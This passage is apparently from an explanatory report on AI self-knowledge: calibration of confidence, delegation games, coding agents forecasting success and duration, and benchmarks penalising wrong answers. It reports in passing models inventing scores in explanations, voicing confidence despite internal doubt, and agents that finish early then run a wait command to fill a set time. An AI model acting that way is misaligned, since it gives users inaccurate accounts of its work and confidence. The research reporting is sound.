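A language model generates text with some randomness, so it may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and took the fraction of right answers as its true probability of knowing the answer. They added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict this probability from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and separated the questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.86.

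The model's estimate also changed when a relevant document was added, although the training had used only questions without documents. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. When the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%.

Other kinds of task were harder. The table compares a model trained to predict its success using only trivia with one also trained on arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither model was trained on the school maths problems.

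| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at ranking arithmetic problems by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its confidence levels were wrong. A correction curve could fix those levels. For story completion, the model gave nearly everything a low score and ranked the cases poorly, so a curve would have helped much less.

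A model could also do well on these measures by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same design on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model averaged 46% confidence on questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other got right. The second averaged 48% and 41%. Each model therefore had some knowledge specific to itself, but the gap is small, and general difficulty probably accounts for most of the estimate. This limits the estimate's value to a team, because good hand-offs depend on partners failing on different questions.

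### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that it knows the answer. Anyone can do this, and it adds only a few words to the response. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to give its estimate this way but saw no major advantage in early experiments, so they used a separate output added to the model instead.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply looked equally definite, and only their disagreement showed that the model was guessing. Ten attempts take about ten times as much computation as one, though for multiple-choice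 questions a researcher can often read the probability of each option from a single run.

The third method is to train a probe, a small calculation that turns the model's internal activity into a confidence estimate. Once trained, the probe takes little compute to run, and it can give an estimate before the model has written anything. But the method requires a large set of questions with known answers and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

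Developers can combine the methods. In one of the 2022 experiments, the model saw five of its own answers before it judged whether one of them was right. This improved its judgement on short answers, but helped less with long ones such as computer programs.

### What a trained model learns about itself

A probe might learn to recognise when the model is right, or only something correlated with being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated which in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about arithmetic, medicine, science and other academic subjects. The models gave each estimate before answering and couldn't reason step by step.

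The researchers split the data by topic so that a model couldn't succeed just by remembering similar questions. In medicine, for example, the models trained on 18 categories, including surgery and psychiatry, and the test covered eyes, skin and physiology. The arithmetic split was much less strict, because the models trained on harder multiplication and easy addition before the test on easy multiplication.

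Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The correlation between this confidence and accuracy on the test topics averaged 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After training, they read the confidence from a probe instead, and the correlation averaged 0.73. It rose for every model and every dataset.

The comparison changes both the method and the model, because it sets a percentage stated by a model without the extra training against a probe on a model with it. The models without the extra training also received the question as plain text, not in the chat format that many of them had been trained on. Asking for a percentage may therefore work better in ordinary use than 0.04 suggests. The extra training adjusted the rest of the model along with the probe, and the adjusted copy could no longer answer questions, so a product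 would need to keep the original for that.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with two other quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how strongly it favoured any one option, right or wrong. If the model gives option *j* a probability $p_j$ and there are *M* options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

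This is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one.

On the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic the order reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. Most of the models showed the same pattern. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence again followed consistency.

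The difference seems to depend on how close a question is to the training data. Across 38,581 test questions, the models' confidence was closer to their accuracy on familiar material and closer to their consistency on unfamiliar material, with many exceptions. The models also learned to track their consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later learned their accuracy on the training questions, but this didn't carry over to new topics.

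This is probably because consistency depends only on the model's own tendencies, so the model can estimate it for any question. Accuracy also depends on the facts, so a model has to learn from its record where it tends to be right. Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, and tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model. Unit 7 has both kinds of knowledge when it reads its own motor current and knows from past trips that it gets stuck on ramps.

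### The same wrong answer every time

When a competent model keeps giving the same answer, that answer is usually right, but a model that has learned something false can be consistently wrong. Suppose a travel agent uses a small model to answer customers' questions and takes over whenever the model's confidence is below 60%. A customer asks whether the capital of Australia is Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth. The table shows three states the model could be in.

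| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows | 94% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| It is guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| It has learned a mistake | 3% | 94% | 2% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.79 |

If the model's confidence follows consistency, the travel agent takes over when the model is guessing but not when it has learned a wrong answer. Asking the model ten times doesn't reveal the mistake, because about nine of the answers will be Sydney. A stricter threshold doesn't help either, because at 80% the agent would take over this question but also every question that the model gets right 94% of the time.

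Suppose the model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, guesses on 25 and has learned a mistake about 15, with the same probabilities as in the table. The agent gets 80% right on any group of questions. If the model's confidence follows consistency, the agent receives only the 25 guesses, and the team gets about 77 right, fewer than the 80 the agent would get alone. If confidence followed accuracy, the agent would also receive the 15 mistakes, and the team would get about 88 right.

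There were many such mistakes on the medical test. Qwen3.5-9B never estimated its chance of being correct at less than 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, although its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from the inside, since it may be as confident in a false belief as in a true one.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether it holds for larger models or models that reason before they answer. A model that works through the question might remember that Australia's parliament is in Canberra and notice the conflict. In the meantime, the travel agent could check a random sample of the confident answers against a reliable source. The checked answers could also help train a probe on travel questions, and the arithmetic results suggest that its confidence might follow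 accuracy more closely on those questions.

### Passing questions to a teammate

A good estimate is useful to a team only if the model acts on it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models do this, using a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a simulated teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many right answers as possible.

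Each of the 17 models first took an ordinary test, so that Ackerman knew which questions it could answer. At the start of the game, the model was shown 50 other questions with its own answers and whether the teammate had got each one right, but it usually wasn't told whether its own answers were right. It then decided whether to answer each question in the game itself or delegate it to the teammate. The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

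If the model and the teammate each answer 40% of questions correctly and their successes are unrelated, perfect delegation would raise the team's accuracy to 64%. Out of every 100 questions, the model would keep the 40 it can answer correctly and pass on the other 60, of which the teammate would get 24 right.

Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they could judge their teammate's ability to some extent. Many also tended to answer the questions themselves when they had got them right on the earlier test. Visible signs of difficulty could explain some of this tendency, so Ackerman controlled for each question's topic, its length and, where possible, the model's own guess at how many graduates would know the answer. The remaining correlation between being right on the test and choosing to answer was at most 0.3. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's answer probabilities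 on the test instead of its correctness, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

Only the team that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, met the National Academies committee's standard that a team should outperform both of its members. It scored 5.4 percentage points above its better member on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points above on short-answer factual questions. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone.

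Ackerman found several likely reasons. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models in particular tended to answer questions themselves. Grok 3, by contrast, passed questions to a teammate that had got only 5 out of 50 right, and sometimes named the answer it would have given. The models also misread signs of difficulty. For example, several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions.

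The models' explanations were little help. When Claude Opus 4.1 was free to explain its choices, it sometimes invented a score for its first 50 answers, giving 22% in one explanation, 64% in another and 36% in a third. Like Nelson and Narens, Ackerman treats behaviour as better evidence than self-report. In most of the comparisons, the models' stated confidence depended more on surface signs of difficulty than their decisions in the game did.

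The models might have produced this result without assessing their confidence. If a model selects its next output from options that include both a possible answer and the signal for "delegate", it could select a strong answer automatically. To test this, another version of the game had the model choose only between answering and delegating, and showed it the question again if it chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained.

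### Avoiding an answer it can't see

A model may know that it has an answer without being able to predict what that answer will be. The Second Chance Game tests for this ability to predict by showing a model a question from the earlier test, telling it that its previous answer was wrong without revealing that answer, and asking it to choose a different one. To follow that instruction, the model has to work out what it would have said.

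Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of a prompt changes. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version of the game in which the previous response had been "lost in transmission", and measured how much more often a model changed its answer in the game itself. A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed only about half as many answers as they should have.

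A model could get a positive score without anticipating its own answer, for instance by choosing at random, picking an option it considered implausible or making its choices noisier. Random choice would give chance-level accuracy on questions the model had previously got wrong, picking implausible options would make it avoid its original second choice, and noise would spread its probabilities more widely. Only three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, beat the neutral version and passed all the checks for these strategies on both sets of multiple-choice questions. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, reports that when GPT-4.1 changed an answer, it chose its original second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones, compared with 33% for a random pick from the other three options.

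Oddly, the models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure. A person who was sure they would have said B could easily avoid B, and would have trouble only if they had been torn between B and C. The models' pattern would also appear if the correction weakened whichever answer was ahead, letting a close second choice overtake it. That would require some internal trace of the original answer, but not a clear prediction of what the model would say.

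The Delegate Game is much closer to ordinary teamwork. In most conversations a model can see its previous answer, so it rarely needs to reconstruct it.

### Why guessing pays

The way developers score language models may partly explain why the models tend to answer a question rather than pass on it. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure should still guess, because the guess is worth 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The other, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know".

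They propose taking points away for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of

$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is positive when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, set *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for *k*:

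$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 90% confidence, a model's expected gain from answering is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. At 75% the expected gain is zero, and at 60% it is −0.6 points.

Under ordinary scoring, the two machines that each solved 80 tasks out of 100 both get 80 points. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Machine A still answers everything, because its confidence is always 80%, and it gets 80 − 60 = 20 points. Machine B skips the 20 tasks on which its confidence is 60% and keeps all 80 points.

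Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each test to state the threshold, because otherwise developers have to guess how cautious the examiner wants the model to be. They also want the main benchmarks to include the penalties, because developers have little reason to improve a model's score on a separate honesty test if that lowers its scores on the benchmarks that get the most attention.

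Penalties encourage a model to hold back, but they don't identify which answers are wrong. A model that has firmly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital will still give that answer. Some errors also come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out.

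An exam also differs from a team, where "I don't know" passes the question to someone who may answer it. The model should then compare itself with its partner, as in the rule that Nalisnick and colleagues give, and the penalty matters only if handing over has a cost. Suppose the person is right with probability *h*, a wrong answer costs *k* points whoever gives it, and each hand-over costs *c* points of the person's time. The model should answer when

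$$p - k(1-p) > h - k(1-h) - c$$

which simplifies to *p* > *h* − *c*/(1 + *k*). For a person who is right 85% of the time, a penalty of 3 and a hand-over cost of 0.2 points, the threshold is 80%. A model that has learned a fixed threshold from exams will therefore hand over too much to some partners and too little to others.

### Abstentions and false answers in late 2026

One current benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, does penalise wrong answers. It asks hard factual questions about law, health, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis, the independent AI testing company behind it, calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1 point, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

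When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The table compares it with the previous version, and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
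| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The share of right answers rose by 12 points and the share of wrong ones fell by 12, while partial answers and abstentions together stayed at about 9%. The newer model therefore seems to have more knowledge, but it doesn't leave more questions unanswered. Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026, so the two rows may not cover exactly the same set.

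The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, to the questions it didn't answer correctly. For Fable 5.2 this works out to 12/21, or more than half. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that always answered "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8%. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate of all the models tested but only 15th at avoiding false answers.

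On factual questions without reference material, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score. This looks more like a lower threshold for answering than a better sense of what it knows. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model had some internal sign of doubt about an answer but presented it to the user confidently.

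Which behaviour makes the better teammate depends on the human partner. Suppose a more cautious model gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%. Out of 100 questions, it answers fewer than 2 wrongly and leaves about 38 to its partner, while Fable 5.2 leaves about 9. If the partner can look things up and gets 85% of the leftover questions right, the team with the cautious model gets about 93 right and the team with Fable 5.2 about 87. If the partner gets only half of them right, the teams get about 79 and 84 right. The cautious model is the better teammate only if the partner gets more than about 65% of the leftover questions right and has time to answer four times as many as Fable 5.2 would leave.

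## Coding agents that forecast their own success

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps, for example to fix a bug. It may work for an hour before anyone finds out whether it has succeeded, whereas a language model answers a trivia question in seconds. Coding agents are convenient for studying self-tracking because researchers can run hidden tests on the finished code and compare the results with the agent's forecast.

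### Three decisions for a developer

Suppose a developer could fix a bug herself in 60 minutes. If she delegates it to an agent, she spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 20 minutes checking the result, and if the agent fails, another 60 fixing the bug herself. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, delegating takes her 30 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes on average, which is less than 60 when *p* is above 50%.

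Halfway through the attempt, she has already written the instructions. Letting the agent finish will take her another 20 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes on average, so she should interrupt it only if *p* falls below 33%. When it finishes, she could skip the 20-minute check. If a mistake that reaches customers would add five hours to her work, and her check would catch it, she should do the check whenever 300(1 − *p*) is more than 20.

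| Time of the forecast | Decision | Best choice in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Whether to delegate | Delegate if *p* is above 50% |
| During the task | Whether to interrupt | Interrupt if *p* is below 33% |
| After the task | Whether to check the result | Check if *p* is below 93% |

A 40% chance of success is therefore too low to justify starting an agent, but high enough to let it keep working if it is already halfway through. Once the agent has finished, its work still needs checking even if the chance that it succeeded is 90%.

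### Forecasts on short tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first tested forecasts that models made before attempting a task. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python problems and asked each model how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing later would be a very costly mistake. In a separate step, the models tried to solve the problems. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a problem before giving its forecast.

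Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the problems better than chance. More capable models didn't generally forecast better. The Claude family was an exception, since its more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to have higher AUROC. Even so, most Claude models ranked the problems less well than several Llama and GPT models.

### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers in a row, each to solve one Python problem for $1, with a $1 penalty for failure. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see its earlier offers and decisions, and whether it had succeeded on the contracts it accepted.

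The researchers drew the problems from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable problems, so half the offers were solvable. A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would make an average of 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. It had not become any better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones, since its AUROC had not improved.

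A model can earn more without getting better at ranking problems if it starts using its ranking to choose which offers to accept. Suppose 50 of 100 offers are solvable, and the model gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts all 100, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about, and 35 of those are solvable, it makes $35 − $15 = $20.

All the models remained overconfident. Even after a history in which half the problems were too hard for them, they predicted they would solve more than half of the next ones.

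### Sensible choices from bad estimates

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but that the estimates themselves were inaccurate. For example, a model might believe it has an 80% chance of fulfilling a contract when the true chance is 50%.

$$\text{Expected profit, as the model sees it} = 0.8 \times \$1 - 0.2 \times \$1 = \$0.60$$

$$\text{True expected profit} = 0.5 \times \$1 - 0.5 \times \$1 = \$0$$

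Accepting makes sense for anyone who believes the first figure. By the model's forecast, nine such contracts would earn $5.40, but on average they earn nothing. If the penalty were $2, the forecast would still show a gain of 40 cents per contract, so the model would accept and lose an average of 50 cents each time.

To test for rationality, Barkan and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which each model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. They allowed the threshold to vary with the model's earnings so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They also showed that the models were risk-averse. For example, a model that gives a $1 loss twice the weight of a $1 gain should accept only if its confidence, *p*, is more than 2(1 − *p*), which means above 67%.

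Risk aversion helps explain why a small drop in confidence could cause a large drop in acceptances. Suppose a model accepts an offer only when it estimates at least a 75% chance of success, and its estimates are spread evenly between 70% and 90%. It accepts three-quarters of the offers. If every estimate falls by 10 points, it accepts only a quarter.

This evidence of rationality is weaker than it seems. A model that accepts every contract fits a threshold of zero perfectly, whether or not it uses its estimates. The models also gave the estimate and the decision in the same short reply, which made it easy for the two to agree. The finding that every model valued more money above less adds no further evidence, because the equation the researchers used to calculate those values guarantees that result for any thresholds between 0 and 100%. The evidence is most convincing for models that declined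 about half the offers.

If choices do follow estimates, correcting the estimates should improve the choices without any change to how the model weighs gains and losses.

### Updating the forecast on longer tasks

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues ran agents on 499 of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls on each problem, such as opening a file or running a program. It estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its solution.

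All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first call. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the rest. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about a problem.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve and more slowly on problems they would fail. Suppose an agent initially forecasts a 70% chance of success on each of two problems. After five calls, it forecasts 90% for the one it will solve and 73% for the other, and after forty calls it forecasts 90% for both. A developer deciding whether to interrupt the agent would learn more from the forecasts after five calls than from those after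 forty.

### A harder test at every stage

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared all three stages on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose tasks typically require changes to several files. The models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One copy of a model did the task, and other copies of the same model forecast the result.

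Before the task, the forecaster could read the existing code but not run it. During the task, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change. In a variant of this last stage, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving its forecast. Each cell below gives the average forecast, then the AUROC.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
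|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

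If the developer in the earlier example believed GPT's average forecast of 70%, she would delegate and expect to spend 48 minutes. At the true success rate of 35%, she would spend 69 minutes, more than if she had done the work herself. Overconfidence after the task could waste much more of her time. Only about a fifth of the changes that Gemini rated close to 100% likely to work did so. If she left five of those changes unchecked, she would save 100 minutes, but about four mistakes would reach customers and she would lose 20 hours to them.

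All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work, when they had less information, than after it. But with only 100 tasks, and just 22 successes for Gemini, chance could easily have produced the differences. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the task (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

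A plausible reason for the pattern is that a tidy-looking change is reassuring. One task involved adding a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying software. After seeing the finished change, the forecaster raised its estimate to 82% and said that the logic seemed sound, but the change failed.

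Models' favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about the other's changes as well as their own. GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own.

### Doubts that don't help

As the agents worked, GPT's confidence fell on 71% of the tasks and Claude's on 97%. This moved average confidence closer to the true success rate for a while, and Claude ended up too pessimistic, forecasting 17% at the last checkpoint when the true rate was 27%. But confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38. A developer who interrupted Claude whenever its confidence dropped sharply would therefore have been at least as likely to stop a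 successful attempt as a failing one.

The Sonnet models in the 2025 experiment had grown more confident as they worked. The results may differ because of who made the forecast. In that study the agent judged its own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues gave an unfinished attempt to a fresh copy and told it to consider signs of confusion. An unfinished attempt naturally has flaws. In both studies, though, a change in confidence during the task was a poor reason to interrupt the agent.

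### Asking for bugs, and recalibrating

Telling the forecaster to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one case, a model had added a single line so that a library website would show an extra identifier for each book, and the change failed. An ordinary forecaster had given it an 85% chance of success. The forecaster looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out. Forecasts that included a search for bugs cost about 52 cents each, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones.

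The instruction could have helped by lowering the model's confidence in all its changes, or mainly in the ones that were wrong. Kaddour and colleagues separated these two effects.

| Average fall in confidence | On changes that worked | On changes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

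Gemini and Claude seem to have found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant. GPT just lowered all its estimates, which a developer can do with a formula.

Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from past forecasts to actual results. This cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT looked for bugs. The 0.01 figure probably overstates the improvement. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate by about 5 percentage points, so an error that small would be hard to repeat.

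This kind of rescaling never changes the ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.58. The developer now knows that most of GPT's changes fail, so she will stop delegating this kind of work or at least check all of it. But if she has time to check only one of several changes, the corrected numbers are no better than the originals for choosing which one. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found a similar result with several open coding models. Recalibration improved their probabilities but made them little better at predicting which programs would work.

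### Training an agent to predict failure

Instead of correcting forecasts afterwards, developers can reward an agent for making good ones. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this with a small, older open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text games and a simulated online shop. At every step, the agent stated its confidence *c* that it would eventually succeed. Once the attempt ended, with *Y* = 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step earned a reward of

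$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Under this reward, an agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If the true chance is 50% and the agent says 80%, it earns 0.96 when it succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, an average of 0.66. If it says 50%, it always earns 0.75.

Hathidara trained the agent as it played one of the games, which reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at the game. After training, the agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. If coding agents learn in the same way, such training would be more useful to a developer for choosing which tasks to delegate than for deciding when to interrupt.

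A much simpler formula, using only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output, might help with interruptions. In recorded attempts, it predicted success better than the trained confidence did in both text games, though not in the online shop. The trained confidence still contained some information that the formula lacked, so a developer could use both.

### How long the work will take

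A developer who needs a fix before a meeting also has to know how long the agent will take. In early tests, models estimated this poorly. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long, on tasks that mostly took seconds. It also seemed to rate harder tasks as slower. When Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task was quicker, GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two. A model can't observe how fast it produces text, and the speed depends partly on the computer running the model.

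In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) repeated the test with newer agents on 222 tasks, including programming, research and office work. In other runs, they asked the agents to work for a set time.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median time taken | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
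| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical error | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Runs that ended within 5% of a set time | 4% | 63% | 39% |

If Astra forecasts 15 minutes, a typical error means the job takes about 5 minutes or about 44. Unlike Astra, people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

Sol's errors are easier to correct than Astra's. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average for both quick and slow tasks, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Astra's were only 1.4 times too long on average, but individual forecasts were far off in both directions, so no single correction would fix them.

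Astra was by far the best at working for a set time, although its forecasts were no better than Fable's. An agent can track elapsed time without knowing how long a task will take. Astra also didn't always work for the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent seemed to finish early and then ran a command that made it wait. Asking for about 16 times as much working time raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks.

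The agents were much better at saying how long a job had taken when they could see the timestamped record of their work. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the clues to time, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' errors grew to a factor of about 2.6. The agents seem to rely mainly on timestamps, so a team that wants accurate times should give its agent access to a clock.

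### Models released since mid-2026

The success rates in the two forecasting studies are out of date. Barkan and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer agents complete much harder work. On the 60 hard engineering tasks in *sudo L7* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, passed 32%. With progress this fast, a recalibration curve fitted to Fable 5.1's record could make Fable 5.2's forecasts about 20 points too low on these tasks.

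Agents still have difficulty judging their finished work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models sequences of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agent submitted its work when it considered a request complete. Hidden tests then checked the work, but the agent did not see the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, failed the tests on 16% of the requests it had considered complete. The agents ran their own tests before submitting, but these often missed the mistakes.

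The researchers also asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished code was correct, without telling them who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time. If half of that code was correct, that accuracy equals an AUROC of 0.53, in line with the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews. The models answered only yes or no, so the result doesn't show whether they would still have greatly overestimated the average chance of success.

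Missed mistakes also led to later failures. A request that built on broken code failed about twice as often as one that built on sound code, and on average the agents completed only 51% of the sequences. When they learned that their work had failed the tests and had one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. The repairs sometimes broke other things, but the outside check gave the agents information they couldn't supply themselves.

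This changes when a developer should check. In the earlier example, she could skip the check at a 95% chance of success because she would lose five hours to a missed mistake. If later work builds on the mistake and she loses ten hours instead, the threshold for skipping the check rises from 93% to about 97%, so she should check. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on 95% of requests has only a 36% chance of completing 20 without a mistake.

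## Agents that must notice a limit and then stop or ask

When a coding agent forecasts a 40% chance of success, the developer still doesn't know what is wrong or whether she could help. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a report, in euros, on all the shop's large orders from the past ten years. The agent can't know what counts as a large order, because the owner never wrote that down. It needs a tool to look up old exchange rates. It can't cover all ten years, because the database goes back only five.

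Each limit calls for a different response. The agent should ask the owner what counts as large, look up the exchange rates without bothering her, and tell her that five of the years are missing. The wrong response can waste time or mislead the owner, because searching won't turn up a figure that only she knows, and a report with five invented years looks the same as a complete one.

### Information that only a person has

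*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for information they can't find. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, started with 150 software tasks and 150 database questions that good models could usually solve. They then removed essential details or made them vague. This created 1,131 gaps (almost four per task), which they call blockers.

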